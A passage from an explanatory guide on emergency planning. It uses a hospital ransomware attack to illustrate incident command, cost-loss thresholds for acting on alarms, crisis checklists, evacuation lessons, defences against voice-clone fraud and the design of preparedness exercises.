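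Outside contacts are more useful when the organisations have already agreed what they will do. Bernal and colleagues recommend mutual aid agreements that settle liability, payment and procedures before a crisis. The neighbouring hospital's promise to take stroke patients should say who pays and give a phone number that someone answers at all hours.

Planners easily forget to set conditions for standing down. If the hospital reconnects too early, the attackers can start encrypting again, but every delay keeps nurses copying drug doses by hand, with a risk of error each time. The plan might let the technician reconnect as soon as she finds that the cause was an ordinary fault. After a real attack, it might require her and a director to agree that the intruders have gone and that the backups are clean.

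A plan covering all this could run to a hundred pages, but FEMA lists long, overly detailed plans that responders do not use among the most common mistakes. The people who maintain the plan can keep the full version, while the people on duty need only their own part, written in short, active sentences. FEMA gives "The EOC is then activated" as an example of a passive sentence that leaves out who activates the emergency operations centre.

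### Assigning roles with the Incident Command System

In the United States, responders usually assign roles through the Incident Command System (ICS), which FEMA includes in its national system for managing incidents of every size. Californian and federal fire agencies developed it in the 1970s, after crews from different agencies fought wildfires in 1970 using different job titles, radio terms and chains of command. Many hospitals use an adapted version.

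ICS puts one incident commander in charge, who sets the objectives and is responsible for every function she has not delegated. As the response grows, she can appoint four chiefs. The operations chief directs the work, and the planning chief tracks the situation and prepares for the next few hours. The logistics chief finds people and supplies, and the finance and administration chief records what the response costs. She can also appoint officers for safety, public information and liaison with other organisations. At ten past three on Sunday, the hospital's night manager does all these jobs, and she hands them over as people arrive. Each person reports to only one supervisor, so that a nurse does not receive contradictory orders from a consultant and a technician.

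Span of control is the number of people one supervisor directs. ICS training traditionally puts it at three to seven, with five as the target. Suppose the hospital has fifteen wards. If the nurse in charge of each ward reported to the night manager, the manager would spend the first hour listening to radio reports. Instead, she asks three senior nurses to look after five wards each. She then directs only five people: the three senior nurses, the technician and one person who deals with outside organisations. The same ratio works for much larger responses. A commander with five supervisors, each directing five more supervisors with five workers each, can reach 125 workers.

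A more senior person who arrives does not automatically take command. If the chief executive comes in at five o'clock, she can leave the night manager in charge. If she does take over, the manager first briefs her and everyone hears about the change. The toolkit by Bernal and colleagues includes the standard form for this briefing and an event log that will help whoever writes the after-action report.

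The ransomware attack is also a crime, so the police will want to preserve evidence on the servers that the technicians want to wipe. ICS handles shared responsibility through unified command, in which the leaders of the organisations agree on a single set of objectives and a single plan, and each organisation keeps authority over its own staff. Here they might agree that the technicians will copy the disks before wiping them. Unified command cannot force an agreement, so the hospital and the police would do better to discuss the disks before an attack.

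How well ICS suits unlikely emergencies is debatable. Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre studied nine disasters and argued in 2006 that it works best when its users already form a community and face routine demands. Those conditions fit fire crews better than a hospital's night staff. The hospital can still use the parts that staff can learn in a short briefing, mainly having a single commander, one supervisor for each person, and no more than about five people under each supervisor.

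### When to act on an uncertain alarm

When the night manager hears from the second ward, she cannot tell whether the cause is an attack or a broken server. Suppose disconnecting the network costs £1 million in cancelled operations, diverted patients and overtime. If the attack is real, disconnecting within minutes avoids £20 million of the £40 million loss.

Call the cost of the step C, the loss it avoids L, and the probability that the threat is real p. If the manager acts, the hospital pays C whether or not there is an attack. If she does nothing, the hospital loses an extra L with probability p, which averages p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when p × L > C, or

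p > C / L

For the hospital, the threshold is £1 million divided by £20 million, or 5%. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. A fruit grower can use it to decide how likely a frost must be before it is worth heating the orchard.

The planners can estimate p from how often attacks and ordinary faults would set off the trigger. They put the chance of an attack at 2% a year, or one in fifty years. Suppose that over the same fifty years nine faults will also stop two wards from opening their records within fifteen minutes. An attack then causes one trigger in ten, so p is 10%. This is above the 5% threshold, so the manager should disconnect the network every time, although nine shutdowns in ten will be unnecessary. The ten shutdowns cost £10 million, and the one that stops an attack saves £20 million. At the threshold, the hospital would accept nineteen needless shutdowns for each useful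 one.

The earlier break-even chance of 0.02% a year for training the night staff to disconnect the network counted only the £2,000 cost of the training. Nine needless shutdowns in fifty years add an average of £180,000 a year. With these false alarms included, the training is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an incident is above about 1%. The planners' estimate of 2% is still above this, but by much less than they had thought.

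The result also depends on the shutdown working. If the manager acts in time in only half of attacks, the step avoids £10 million on average, the figure the planners used to cost the training. The threshold doubles to 10%, so an alarm that is right one time in ten only just justifies a shutdown. In general, a step that avoids a fraction e of the loss has a threshold of C / (e × L). Delay also raises the threshold. If the manager waits forty minutes for the technician, she will know much more about whether the attack is real, but the shutdown may by then avoid only £2 million, and she would need to be more than 50% sure of the attack to order it.

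A smaller step can be worth taking on weaker evidence. Suppose a blue switch cuts only the hospital's internet connection, which the attackers are using to send commands. Using it costs £100,000 and avoids £8 million of losses in a real attack, so it is worth using when the probability of an attack is above 1.25%. Reports from a single ward might come from ordinary faults sixty times for every real attack, which makes the probability 1 in 61, or 1.6%. That is enough for the blue switch but not for the red one. Using the red switch as well costs a further £900,000 and avoids a further £12 million, so it is worth doing above 7.5%. The probability is 10% after the two-ward alarm, so the hospital can use the blue switch after one report and the red switch after two.

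The money figures are incomplete. Disconnecting the network can delay a blood result that a doctor needs, and planners should count that harm in C. But the hospital might not survive the larger loss, which is a reason to act somewhat below the threshold.

The rule favours steps that staff can undo. If reconnecting the network took a week and cost £8 million, the threshold would be 40% and the two-ward alarm would no longer justify a shutdown. Spending money to speed up reconnection therefore lets the hospital act earlier. A check that rules out common faults within a minute or two also helps, because it raises p without reducing L much.

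The night manager also has her own reputation to consider. Nine times in ten, a shutdown will turn out to have been unnecessary. If she expects as much blame for a needless shutdown as for a missed attack, she will wait until an attack is more likely than not, even though the hospital wants her to act when the probability is 5%. Many airlines address a similar conflict by promising not to punish pilots who abandon a landing and go around. The hospital can promise in writing not to punish her for a needless shutdown, and its managers can thank her the first time the cause turns out to be a faulty server. They should judge her by whether the trigger had occurred, because the outcome is mostly luck.

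### Do written aids help in rare crises?

The manager will have to remember all this at night, probably for the first time in her career. An action card settles the response for her role beforehand, as an if-then plan does for one person's own behaviour. Most of the evidence on such aids comes from medicine, where researchers use simulated emergencies because real ones are rare and hard to experiment on.

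The best-known trial, *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga, Bader, Wong and colleagues, 2013), put 17 operating-room teams from three institutions through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Any one member of staff rarely faces these events, although they are common across a large hospital. Each team used checklists for a randomly assigned half of its crises and worked from memory for the rest. Teams missed 6% of life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% from memory.

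*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* (Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues, 2021) reports a Swedish trial that found almost no benefit from checklists. At 22 primary care centres, 347 staff treated a computerised mannequin in their own resuscitation rooms with their own equipment. The teams ran 100 simulations of two emergencies, a coma from low blood sugar and a cardiac arrest after a wasp sting. Teams were randomly assigned to have checklists in 45 simulations and none in the other 55. The checklists hung on the walls as posters, with a copy on the emergency trolley.

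Each emergency called for five urgent treatments. Teams left out at least one of them in 16 of the 45 simulations with checklists (36%) and in 21 of the 55 without (38%). The checklists made only one of the ten treatments significantly faster. Teams gave enough sugar, or the hormone that raises blood sugar, after a median of 632 seconds instead of 756. This difference may be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for making ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

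A checklist could not have fixed many of the problems in the Swedish trial. Of the 37 teams that used an adrenalin injector, 28 used it incorrectly, for example by holding it upside down or leaving the cap on. Nine teams had trouble finding the sugar solution in their own building. Teams took a median of 186 seconds to give oxygen in the first emergency and 96 seconds in the second, after they had handled the equipment once. Every team had just heard a 40-minute lecture covering the right treatments, so the checklists had less to add. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in missed treatments from 30% to 10%, so they could have overlooked a smaller benefit.

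No one in the Swedish teams was assigned to read the checklist aloud, which probably mattered. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* (Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues, 2023) cites a simulation in which teams performed every critical step only when one member read the list out. In a German pilot, *A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department* (Knoche, Busche and colleagues, 2021), every team appointed a reader. Over 24 simulated emergencies, the six teams of medical students scored 82% of the available points with checklists and 56% without. Experience improved the quality of their chest compressions, but the checklists did not, even though they displayed the correct depth and rate. One reader opened the wrong checklist and took 161 seconds to switch to the right one.

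Checklists can help in real workplaces as well as in the laboratory, despite the Swedish result. The 2023 protocol by Dryver and colleagues also describes a randomised trial in four hospital resuscitation rooms, where teams on shift treated eight simulated crises. They carried out a median of 86% of the key treatments with checklists and 39% without. Emergency department staff handle oxygen and injectors constantly, while primary care staff rarely do. Together these trials suggest that a checklist helps people remember steps they already know how to carry out.

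The benefit may also be smaller than in the 2013 trial. In *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence*, Ebnali Harari, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) tested 24 operating-room teams on four simulated crises, including some with checklists like those used in 2013. The teams missed 29.8% of critical steps with no checklist and 18.3% with a paper one, a reduction of about two-fifths, compared with about three-quarters in 2013. When a headset displayed the checklist, they missed 15.1%, but heart-rate measurements suggested that the headset put more mental strain on the anaesthetists.

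There is little evidence from real emergencies. Dryver and colleagues cite interviews about crises involving 69 patients, in which anaesthetists reported that using an emergency manual had caught omitted steps in 59% of cases. People who choose to use a manual may best remember the times it helped. None of this research is about a manager disconnecting a computer network. A card would probably help her, as it helps an operating team, because her steps are simple and she is likely to forget some of them, but nobody has shown this in a trial.

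### The night manager's card

Checklist designers distinguish two ways of using a list. In Read-Do, somebody reads each step and the team then carries it out. In Do-Confirm, the team works from memory and uses the list afterwards to catch omissions. Do-Confirm would suit the technician, who knows her job. The night manager may never have done any of this before, so her card is for Read-Do:

**Night duty manager: patient records have stopped working**

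*Start when any ward reports that it cannot open patient records.*

1. Go to the switchboard room. Write down the time. Give this card to the operator, who reads each step aloud and ticks it off.
2. Turn off the blue switch (internet).
3. If a second ward reports the same problem within 15 minutes, send a porter to look at the screens on one of the two wards. If the porter confirms the problem, turn off the red switch (whole network). You have the chief executive's permission, signed overleaf. Do not ring anyone first.
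4. If you have not turned off the red switch, ring the IT technician and wait for her advice. If you have, say: "I am declaring a computer emergency and I am in command." Take the radios and the mobile phone from the cabinet under the desk.
5. Ring ambulance control on the mobile. Ask them to take stroke patients to the neighbouring hospital, including any already on the way here.
6. Give a radio to each of the three senior nurses. Tell them to open the paper-chart box by the door of every ward and to unlock the drug cabinets with the keys from the pharmacy safe.
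7. Ring the IT technician, the director on call and the police, in that order. The numbers are overleaf.
8. Every 30 minutes, ask each senior nurse which patients are in danger. Write down the answers.

*If you cannot continue, give this card to the senior nurse in the emergency department, who is now in command.*

*Do not turn either switch back on. The technician decides about the blue switch. She and the director on call decide together about the red one.*

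The card leaves out reasons and probabilities because the planners already weighed them when they chose one ward for the blue switch and two for the red. It lists where the manager can find the radios and keys because the Swedish teams lost time looking for things. Step 5 comes before the call to the technician because the ambulance may arrive before she does.

Parts of the card may still be wrong. The operator might be unable to read it aloud while answering calls, and a porter might take ten minutes to reach the furthest ward. The planners can check by giving the card to a manager who has never seen it and timing her on a quiet night, with the switches left on.

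## How a rehearsed plan changes what individuals do

The night manager's card is useful only once somebody reports that the records have stopped working. At ten past three, the nurse who cannot open a patient's record does not know this is the first sign of an attack. She will probably type her password again, ask a colleague whether his screen has frozen too, and finish her drug round before she rings anyone.

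### What people do in the first minutes

Quarantelli and other sociologists who have studied disaster survivors since the 1950s found that people rarely flee blindly or trample one another. People are much more often too slow to act. They mistake the first signs of danger for something ordinary, carry on with what they were doing, and ask those around them what is going on, which researchers call milling.

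The best-documented example is the evacuation of the World Trade Center in New York on 11 September 2001. *The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,444 people who had got out of the two towers after hijacked aircraft hit them. Of these, 96% said they had acted calmly, but 74% did something else between deciding to leave and setting off: 40% gathered their belongings, 33% looked for friends or colleagues, and 18% made phone calls. On average, respondents set off six minutes after the impact. Those who did two or more such things had about three times the odds of starting late. Since only survivors could answer, the survey may understate how long people delayed.

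Some of this behaviour is sensible, because most alarms are false and a colleague may know more. People may also lose pay by leaving. NIST, the US standards agency that investigated the towers' collapse, reports that many people there were reluctant to leave during a bomb threat in 1977 because employers had docked their wages for leaving before. The hospital addresses the same fear by promising not to punish the night manager for a needless shutdown.

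Past experience and official forecasts can also discourage people from evacuating. After the tsunami of March 2011, Japan's Cabinet Office (2012) interviewed about twenty people in each of several coastal communities. Interviewees described neighbours who died because the 1960 tsunami had not come that far, or because the first forecast of the wave's height had reassured them. Others reached high ground and then went home, where a later wave caught them.

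### If-then plans

The nurse may intend to report computer faults at once but still finish her drug round first. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal ("I want to report faults quickly") from an if-then plan, which specifies when to act and what to do: "If a record will not open, I will ring the night manager." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that, with such a plan, the situation itself triggers the action. Because the nurse has already linked the fault to the phone call, she notices the fault more readily and does not have to decide what to do. This should help most under stress, when people find it hardest to think.

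In an experiment by Gollwitzer and Brandstatter (1997), people watched a video of a man making racist remarks and marked the moments when they would want to answer him. Those who had also made an if-then plan to speak up at those moments did so more promptly when they saw the video again.

Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 such tests, with over 8,000 participants, in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). On average, people with if-then plans scored 0.65 standard deviations higher than people without them (d = 0.65). The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one, compared with 50% if plans made no difference.

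The same two researchers and a colleague later pooled 642 tests. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 on the same scale, depending on whether the tests measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. This means the average planner did better than 61% to 75% of people without a plan. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people badly wanted to reach the goal, and when people rehearsed the plan.

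Hardly any of this research concerns emergencies. Most participants were trying to do things like exercise more, eat better or finish a piece of work. One of the closest tests is a 2010 experiment by Saaid Mendoza, Gollwitzer and David Amodio, in which people playing a computer game had a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot a man who might be armed. Those who had made an if-then plan to ignore his race made fewer mistakes. But they used the plan within minutes, whereas the nurse may have to remember hers for years, and skills fade without practice.

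An automatic response also does harm if it is wrong. People survived some of the evacuations below by following what they had rehearsed, and others by departing from it.

### The World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001

On 26 February 1993 terrorists set off a bomb in the car park under the World Trade Center, killing six people. The explosion filled the stairwells with smoke and disabled the emergency announcement system. The stair lights failed about 75 minutes later. People on the upper floors took one and a half to three hours to get out, and the last office floors emptied after about four hours. Gershon and colleagues note that firefighters found some workers still at their desks six hours after the first order to leave.

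In 2001 the survivors in the World Trade Center's North Tower got out in the roughly 100 minutes before it collapsed. NIST estimates that over 99% of the people in both towers who were below the floors the aircraft hit escaped.

Drills may have helped people leave the World Trade Center in 2001, but so may the building improvements made after the 1993 bombing. After the bombing, the towers' owner, the Port Authority, ran fire drills with the fire department and gave the volunteer wardens on each floor torches, whistles and special training. Two-thirds of the people in the towers in 2001 had taken part in a drill in the previous year. The Port Authority had also spent about $250 million on repairs and safety, including glowing paint on the stairs, battery-powered lights and a new alarm system.

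A larger change was the number of people in the towers. NIST estimates that about 17,400 people were inside when the first aircraft hit, while Fire Engineering's *Have We Learned the Evacuation Lessons?* gives an estimate of 40,000 for 1993. According to NIST, a full tower of about 20,000 people would have taken somewhat more than three hours to empty in 2001. If it had taken three hours and twenty minutes, the smaller crowd would account for 100 minutes of the 140-minute difference between the two evacuations. The better lighting, the paint, the drills, the lack of smoke in much of the building, and everything else would together account for the other 40. NIST also estimates that about 14,000 people would have died if both towers had been full.

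The drills also gave staff little practice at leaving the building. Staff usually gathered in the corridor near a stairwell and listened to instructions. Of the people whom Gershon and colleagues surveyed, 80% had taken part in a drill in the building, but only 10% had ever entered a stairwell during one. People who knew more about the exits and procedures were no quicker to set off or to get out. People who judged the situation serious from the start had nearly four times the odds of setting off promptly. The odds were two to three times as high for people whose employers took preparation seriously, for example by giving staff written plans and making sure that managers joined the drills. Those employers may have differed in other ways too, so this does not prove that the preparations caused the quicker start.

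Occupants of the World Trade Center's South Tower had 16 minutes between the first impact, on the North Tower, and the second, on their own. At about nine o'clock an announcement told them to go back to their offices, but over 90% of those who survived had started to leave before the second aircraft hit. Some took the lifts, which the drills had told them not to use. NIST estimates that leaving without waiting for orders and using the lifts together saved about 3,000 lives in that tower.

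Writers on preparedness often cite Rick Rescorla, the head of security at the bank Morgan Stanley, who made its staff in the World Trade Center practise walking down the stairs. His drills may have helped them leave the South Tower sooner on 11 September 2001, but most would probably have survived without the drills. Nearly all of the bank's roughly 2,700 people in the tower survived, but most of them worked below the floors that the aircraft hit, where only 11 of the tower's occupants died.

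Experience of the 1993 evacuation had mixed effects. Some people told NIST that they left immediately in 2001 because they remembered how long it had taken to get out. Others stopped to ring their families or pick up their belongings because they had regretted not doing so the first time.

### Three buildings in the tsunami of 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan set off a tsunami that left about 19,000 people dead or missing. In Unosumai, a district of the city of Kamaishi, about 600 pupils from two neighbouring schools near the sea escaped a wave more than ten metres high. The press called their escape the miracle of Kamaishi.

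The schools stood outside the likely flood area on the official hazard map. Toriyabe (2018), in a Japanese article on the miracle and tragedy of Kamaishi, describes how a power cut silenced the junior high school's loudspeakers. Its football players were already running and shouting that a tsunami was coming, and other pupils followed on their teachers' instructions. Next door, the primary pupils had gone to their top floor, but they came out when a teacher saw the older children leaving. Everyone went to the schools' planned refuge, a care home one kilometre away. When they saw the cliff behind it crumbling, they carried on to a second refuge and then up a steep hill. The wave flooded the first refuge and left a car in the third floor of the primary school.

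Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher at Gunma University, began advising Kamaishi's schools in 2004. He taught pupils three rules: do not trust the official predictions, do the best you can, and be the first to leave. The last rule counters milling, because one pupil who runs gives the others a cue to follow. According to the Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta's *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*, fewer than 10% of the city's schoolchildren evacuated after an earthquake near the Kuril Islands in 2006. The schools then set aside about ten hours a year for disaster lessons. In the 2011 tsunami, 99.8% of the city's roughly 2,900 pupils survived. The comparison is imperfect because the 2006 earthquake was far away and people in Kamaishi barely felt it.

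*The "Miracle" of Kamaishi* (JAMCO, 2011) reports that pupils and staff dislike the word "miracle" because it makes their survival sound accidental. *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity* (Katada and Kanai, 2016) credits the lessons, but Katada designed them. Accounts of the day also differ. Katada wrote in the magazine Wedge (2011) that a boy suggested leaving the first refuge. In a report by the Tokyo Metropolitan Board of Education, a former pupil said that an elderly resident warned them during the roll call. SEEDS Asia, a disaster-education charity, quotes Katada and Kanai as saying that the primary pupils only narrowly escaped.

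Five of the city's pupils died. Katada writes in Wedge that one of them, a junior high school girl, had followed his teaching and gone to help an elderly neighbour escape. An aftershock toppled a chest of drawers, which crushed her.

A high survival rate among schoolchildren was also normal that day. In *Ghosts of the Tsunami* (2017), Richard Lloyd Parry counted only 75 children in the whole country who died while in their teachers' care. Most schools, with or without Katada's lessons, got their pupils to safety. Better evidence for the lessons comes from another school in Kamaishi, where most pupils had already gone home when the earthquake struck. All of them survived, even though they had no teachers to follow.

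Of the 75 children whose deaths Lloyd Parry counts, 74 were from Okawa primary school in Ishinomaki, further down the coast. Friday Digital's *14 Years After the Ōkawa Elementary Tragedy* reports that the school had 108 pupils, and that ten staff also died. The teachers kept the children in the playground for most of the fifty minutes between the earthquake and the wave, although there was a hill behind the school. Nippon.com's second-anniversary article, *3/11*, says that the school's tsunami manual named no place to evacuate to and that a school bus was waiting nearby. The teachers knew that they might have to leave, but they had to work out where to go while the wave was coming. Friday Digital also reports that the bereaved families won their case in 2019, when the courts finally ruled that the school and the city's education board had broken the law by failing to prepare.

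The third building was the Unosumai disaster prevention centre, which opened in 2010, 4.3 metres above sea level. According to an official inquiry (Kamaishi City, 2014), the city chose the name partly because it made borrowing the money easier. The centre was an official shelter for people who had lost their homes, but it was not a tsunami refuge. One of the proper refuges, the grounds of a shrine, was about 550 metres away. Residents' groups nevertheless used the centre for tsunami drills because it was convenient, and the city allowed this. In the last drill, on 3 March 2011, 101 people went there. The inquiry estimated that 241 people sheltered there when the tsunami came eight days later, and only 34 survived.

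The drills do not explain every death. Some people ran into the centre with the wave close behind them, and others had reached a proper refuge but came back down to look for relatives. The inquiry blamed the city heavily, but a district court ruled in 2017 that the city had not misled residents, and the city settled with one of the families in 2018. Still, people had gone to the centre in the drills and in earlier tsunami alerts, and many went there again. The residents had learned to respond quickly to the right cue, but by going to the wrong place.

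### Japan Airlines flight 516

On 2 January 2024 a Japan Airlines jet landing at Haneda airport in Tokyo hit a coastguard aircraft on the runway and caught fire. Five of the six people on the coastguard aircraft died, but all 379 people on the airliner got out. The announcement system had failed, so the cabin crew used megaphones and shouted. Because of the fire outside, they opened only three of the eight exits. An attendant at the back could not contact the cockpit, judged that the left rear door was safe, and opened it without waiting for permission.

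The crew had practised evacuations every year. They also had pre-delegated authority, since airlines train attendants to open a door on their own judgement if they cannot reach the captain. The passengers had only seen a safety video, but they mostly followed the crew's instructions and left their bags behind. This suggests that a few well-rehearsed people can be enough when everyone else is willing to follow them. It is weak evidence about how much the training added, because there was no identical flight with an untrained crew to compare it with. The fire also spread slowly enough to allow mistakes. The airline said at the time that the last person left about 18 minutes after landing, whereas manufacturers must show that a full aircraft can be evacuated in 90 seconds through half its exits.

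### Preparing at home

Governments ask households to prepare on their own. FEMA advises them to agree on a family plan, sign up for alerts, and keep several days' food and about four litres of water per person per day. The British government's Prepare website, launched in 2024, suggests a similar kit with a torch and a battery radio. The European Union wants households to be able to manage for 72 hours, and Sweden asks for a week.

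About half the Americans in FEMA's 2023 household survey said they were prepared for a disaster, and somewhat more than half had taken at least three of the steps on its list. These figures probably overstate how prepared people are, because respondents judged their own preparations and some of the steps, such as looking up information about a hazard, take much less work than practising how to leave the house.

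Discussing plans in person seems to achieve more than sending leaflets. In a study reported in 2009, David Eisenman and colleagues randomly assigned low-income Latino families in Los Angeles to join small discussion groups or to receive material by post. Among families that had no plan for how members would contact one another, about 70% of those in the discussion groups later said they had made one, compared with 42% of those sent the material.

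Little is known about whether such preparations save lives. In 2016 the nursing researcher Tara Heagele looked for evidence that disaster supply kits help and found almost none. Such evidence is hard to collect because disasters are rare and researchers seldom know what supplies each household had beforehand. Storing water is still worthwhile, because it is cheap and a household will certainly need it if the supply fails. A family can also turn part of its plan into an if-then plan for free, such as "If we can't reach each other by phone, we will meet at the library."

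### When the voice on the phone is a copy

The same kind of plan can protect a family against fraud. Criminals can copy a person's voice from a short recording and use it to call a relative. A grandmother might hear what sounds like her grandson saying that he has crashed a car and needs money within the hour. The caller wants her to act before she can check, so responding quickly is dangerous here, unlike in many other emergencies.

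People are unlikely to detect a cloned voice by ear. When Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) played listeners pairs of voices, they took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. People would therefore rarely act on a plan that begins "if the voice sounds fake". A request for money is a better cue, as in the plan "If anyone rings and asks for money urgently, I will ask for our family word. If they don't know it, I will hang up and ring them on the number I already have."

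Since December 2024, the FBI has advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to verify each other's identity. The US Federal Trade Commission tells people not to trust a caller's voice and to ring the person back on a number they know is theirs. Ringing back is more dependable than the secret word, because a real grandson might forget the word after a crash and a fraudster can claim to have forgotten it. The family should choose a word that none of them has used online, and practise using it. For example, the grandson can ring his grandmother, ask for £500, and see whether she asks for the word.

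Companies need a similar rule because fraudsters also impersonate managers. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer and asked for secret payments. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

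With a call-back rule, the employee would have known what to do however convincing the meeting was: "If anyone asks me to pay a new account, I will ring them on the number in the staff directory before I pay." The cost-loss calculation shows why the rule should apply even when nothing seems wrong. If a call costs £20 of staff time and a fraud would cost £200,000, the call is worth making whenever the chance of fraud is above one in ten thousand. Managers have to tell staff in advance that they will not mind the call, because a junior employee may be embarrassed to check on the finance chief.

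Direct evidence that these rules work is mostly anecdotal. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received calls from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. There seem to be no trials comparing families or firms that have such a rule with those that don't. Research on if-then plans gives some indirect support, since these rules have a clear cue and an action that takes a minute. Staff who handle payments encounter the cue every week, so they get far more practice than the grandmother.

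The hospital's planners can use the same idea to close a gap in the night manager's card. On the card, the technician decides when to turn the blue switch back on, but an attacker could ring the emergency mobile phone, imitating the technician's voice, and say that it is safe. The planners can add a line at the bottom: "If anyone rings to say you can turn a switch back on, hang up and call them on the number overleaf."

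## How organisations run exercises

When the planners time a night manager using the card, they are running a small exercise. Larger exercises can involve thousands of people, but they cost more and so happen less often. Many US organisations follow FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), which replaced a version from 2013. The programme covers designing an exercise, running it, evaluating it and correcting what went wrong. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), recipients of some FEMA grants must submit HSEEP forms.

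### Four types of exercise

The cheapest type is usually the tabletop exercise, a discussion led by a facilitator. Ten of the hospital's staff could hold one in an afternoon without using a computer. They would soon find out whether two people each expect to decide about cancelling operations, or whether nobody does. The discussion would not test the equipment, though. If the technician says she can restore the patient records from the backup in six hours, everyone will plan around that figure, even if the attackers have encrypted the backup too.

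In a drill, people carry out a single task, and somebody measures the result against a standard. The technician could restore the records to a spare computer while a colleague times her. Drills are easy to repeat, which helps catch intermittent faults. If a step fails one time in five, a single attempt has an 80% chance of missing the fault, but ten attempts have only about an 11% chance of missing it (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). However, a drill tests the task in isolation, and in a real attack the technician would also have to answer the director's calls and talk to the police.

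A functional exercise, also called a command-post exercise, tests the people who manage the response. They work in real time, but the organisers usually only simulate the movement of staff and equipment. The night manager would sit in the switchboard room with the real radios, while people in another room, the simulation cell, played the wards, the ambulance service and the police. The hospital might discover that the manager can't think clearly when three senior nurses call at once, but it wouldn't find out whether the wards can work on paper, because no ward would take part.

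In a full-scale exercise, several organisations send real people and vehicles. The hospital might ask volunteers to play patients and have two wards work from paper for a day. It could then check whether the parts of the plan work together, such as whether the keys to the drug cabinets reach the wards before the next medicines are due. The test would still be limited, because the hospital would not disconnect its whole network with 310 inpatients in the building, and staff who can work from paper for a day may not manage it for three weeks.

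The largest American examples are the National Level Exercises, which FEMA runs every two years. Each ends in a full-scale exercise with thousands of participants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). The current one began in April 2026 and will finish in 2027. Legis1, a political news service, reports that the scenario is damage to critical infrastructure from cyberattacks that a terrorist organisation helped carry out. The participants include the state of Colorado and the trade association of investor-owned power companies. The government does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot judge how well the participants did.

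FEMA advises organisations to make their exercises more complex over time, though not necessarily in a fixed order. A hospital that starts with a full-scale exercise may spend a lot of money to learn that nobody knew who could divert ambulances, which it would have learned from a one-hour tabletop exercise.

### Designing a tabletop

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025) draws lessons from 15 studies, most of them about tabletop exercises. Chambers, Khan and colleagues recommend choosing one main aim early because the other choices depend on it, although most of the exercises they reviewed had several. The evidence is thin, since ten of the studies described a single exercise and the lessons often came from the exercise's own designers. Only six studies reported enough about their methods to meet more than half of the reviewers'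 quality criteria.

The hospital wants to find gaps in its plan for the first eight hours. If it were training the players instead, the facilitator would help those who got stuck, and if it were grading them, she would mostly stay silent.

The planners next write objectives. FEMA wants these to be specific and measurable, with a time limit, and gives the example of city staff sending a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. One of the hospital's objectives could be that the night manager decides whether to disconnect the network within five minutes of the second ward's report, without ringing a superior. Researchers who had run 31 tabletops with American health departments recommended designing exercises around problems found in earlier ones, such as confusion over roles, instead of around a scenario.

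The planners choose players by listing the decisions they want to examine and inviting whoever would make each one on a Sunday night. They need a night manager who did not write the card, a switchboard operator, a ward nurse, a ward doctor, the technician, a pharmacist and the director on call. They should also invite people from ambulance control and the neighbouring hospital, because otherwise the players may assume both can help at once. Chambers and colleagues found that such absences lead players to make wrong assumptions about what others can do.

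The researchers who had run 31 tabletops noticed that some people fear making mistakes in front of particular colleagues, and suggested grouping people with similar levels of responsibility. Other studies favoured mixed groups, which bring more expertise to each table. This hospital needs a mixed group because the decisions pass between roles. To reduce the fear of making mistakes, its chief executive could approve the objectives beforehand, open the session and then leave.

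The scenario should be realistic, with the real names of wards and suppliers, and somewhat ambiguous at first. The players should not know beforehand that it involves a cyberattack, because part of the exercise is to see when they begin to suspect one.

The facilitator reveals the scenario through injects, pieces of new information that players receive at set times. For operations-based exercises, FEMA recommends a timed list of injects that gives the sender, recipient, wording, expected response and objective of each. The list can also include contingency injects, for use if players do not respond as expected. For example, if nobody at the hospital thinks about the ambulance, the facilitator can announce that it has arrived. A shorter list is enough for a tabletop.

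At least one evaluator should watch without joining in and write down each decision, who made it, when, and what that person knew at the time. FEMA recommends giving evaluators a guide that lists the important tasks, so that they all look for the same things.

### Three hours at the hospital

Most of the exercises that Chambers and colleagues reviewed lasted between half a day and two days, and some of the shorter ones left less time for discussion. With only three hours, the hospital should limit itself to a few decisions. It could spend ten minutes on the introduction, twenty on each of six injects, ten on a break and forty on the debrief. An invented list might look like this:

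| Scenario time | Inject | Decision it forces | Gap it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:10 | A nurse cannot open a patient's record. | The nurse decides whom to tell, and the night manager decides whether to cut the internet connection. | Nurses ring the IT help desk, which is closed at night. |
| 03:32 | A second ward reported the same fault ten minutes ago. The porter who went to check has not come back. | The manager decides whether to disconnect the whole network without him. | The card does not say how long to wait for the porter. |
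| 03:50 | The telephones are dead. A doctor at the neighbouring hospital rings the emergency mobile to say that their records are freezing too. | The manager and ambulance control decide where to send the stroke patient. | The hospital has an agreement with only one neighbour. |
| 05:00 | A patient is due a blood thinner, and nobody can tell when he had the last dose. | The ward doctor decides whether to give it or wait. | The paper charts are blank, and nobody prints out the current doses. |
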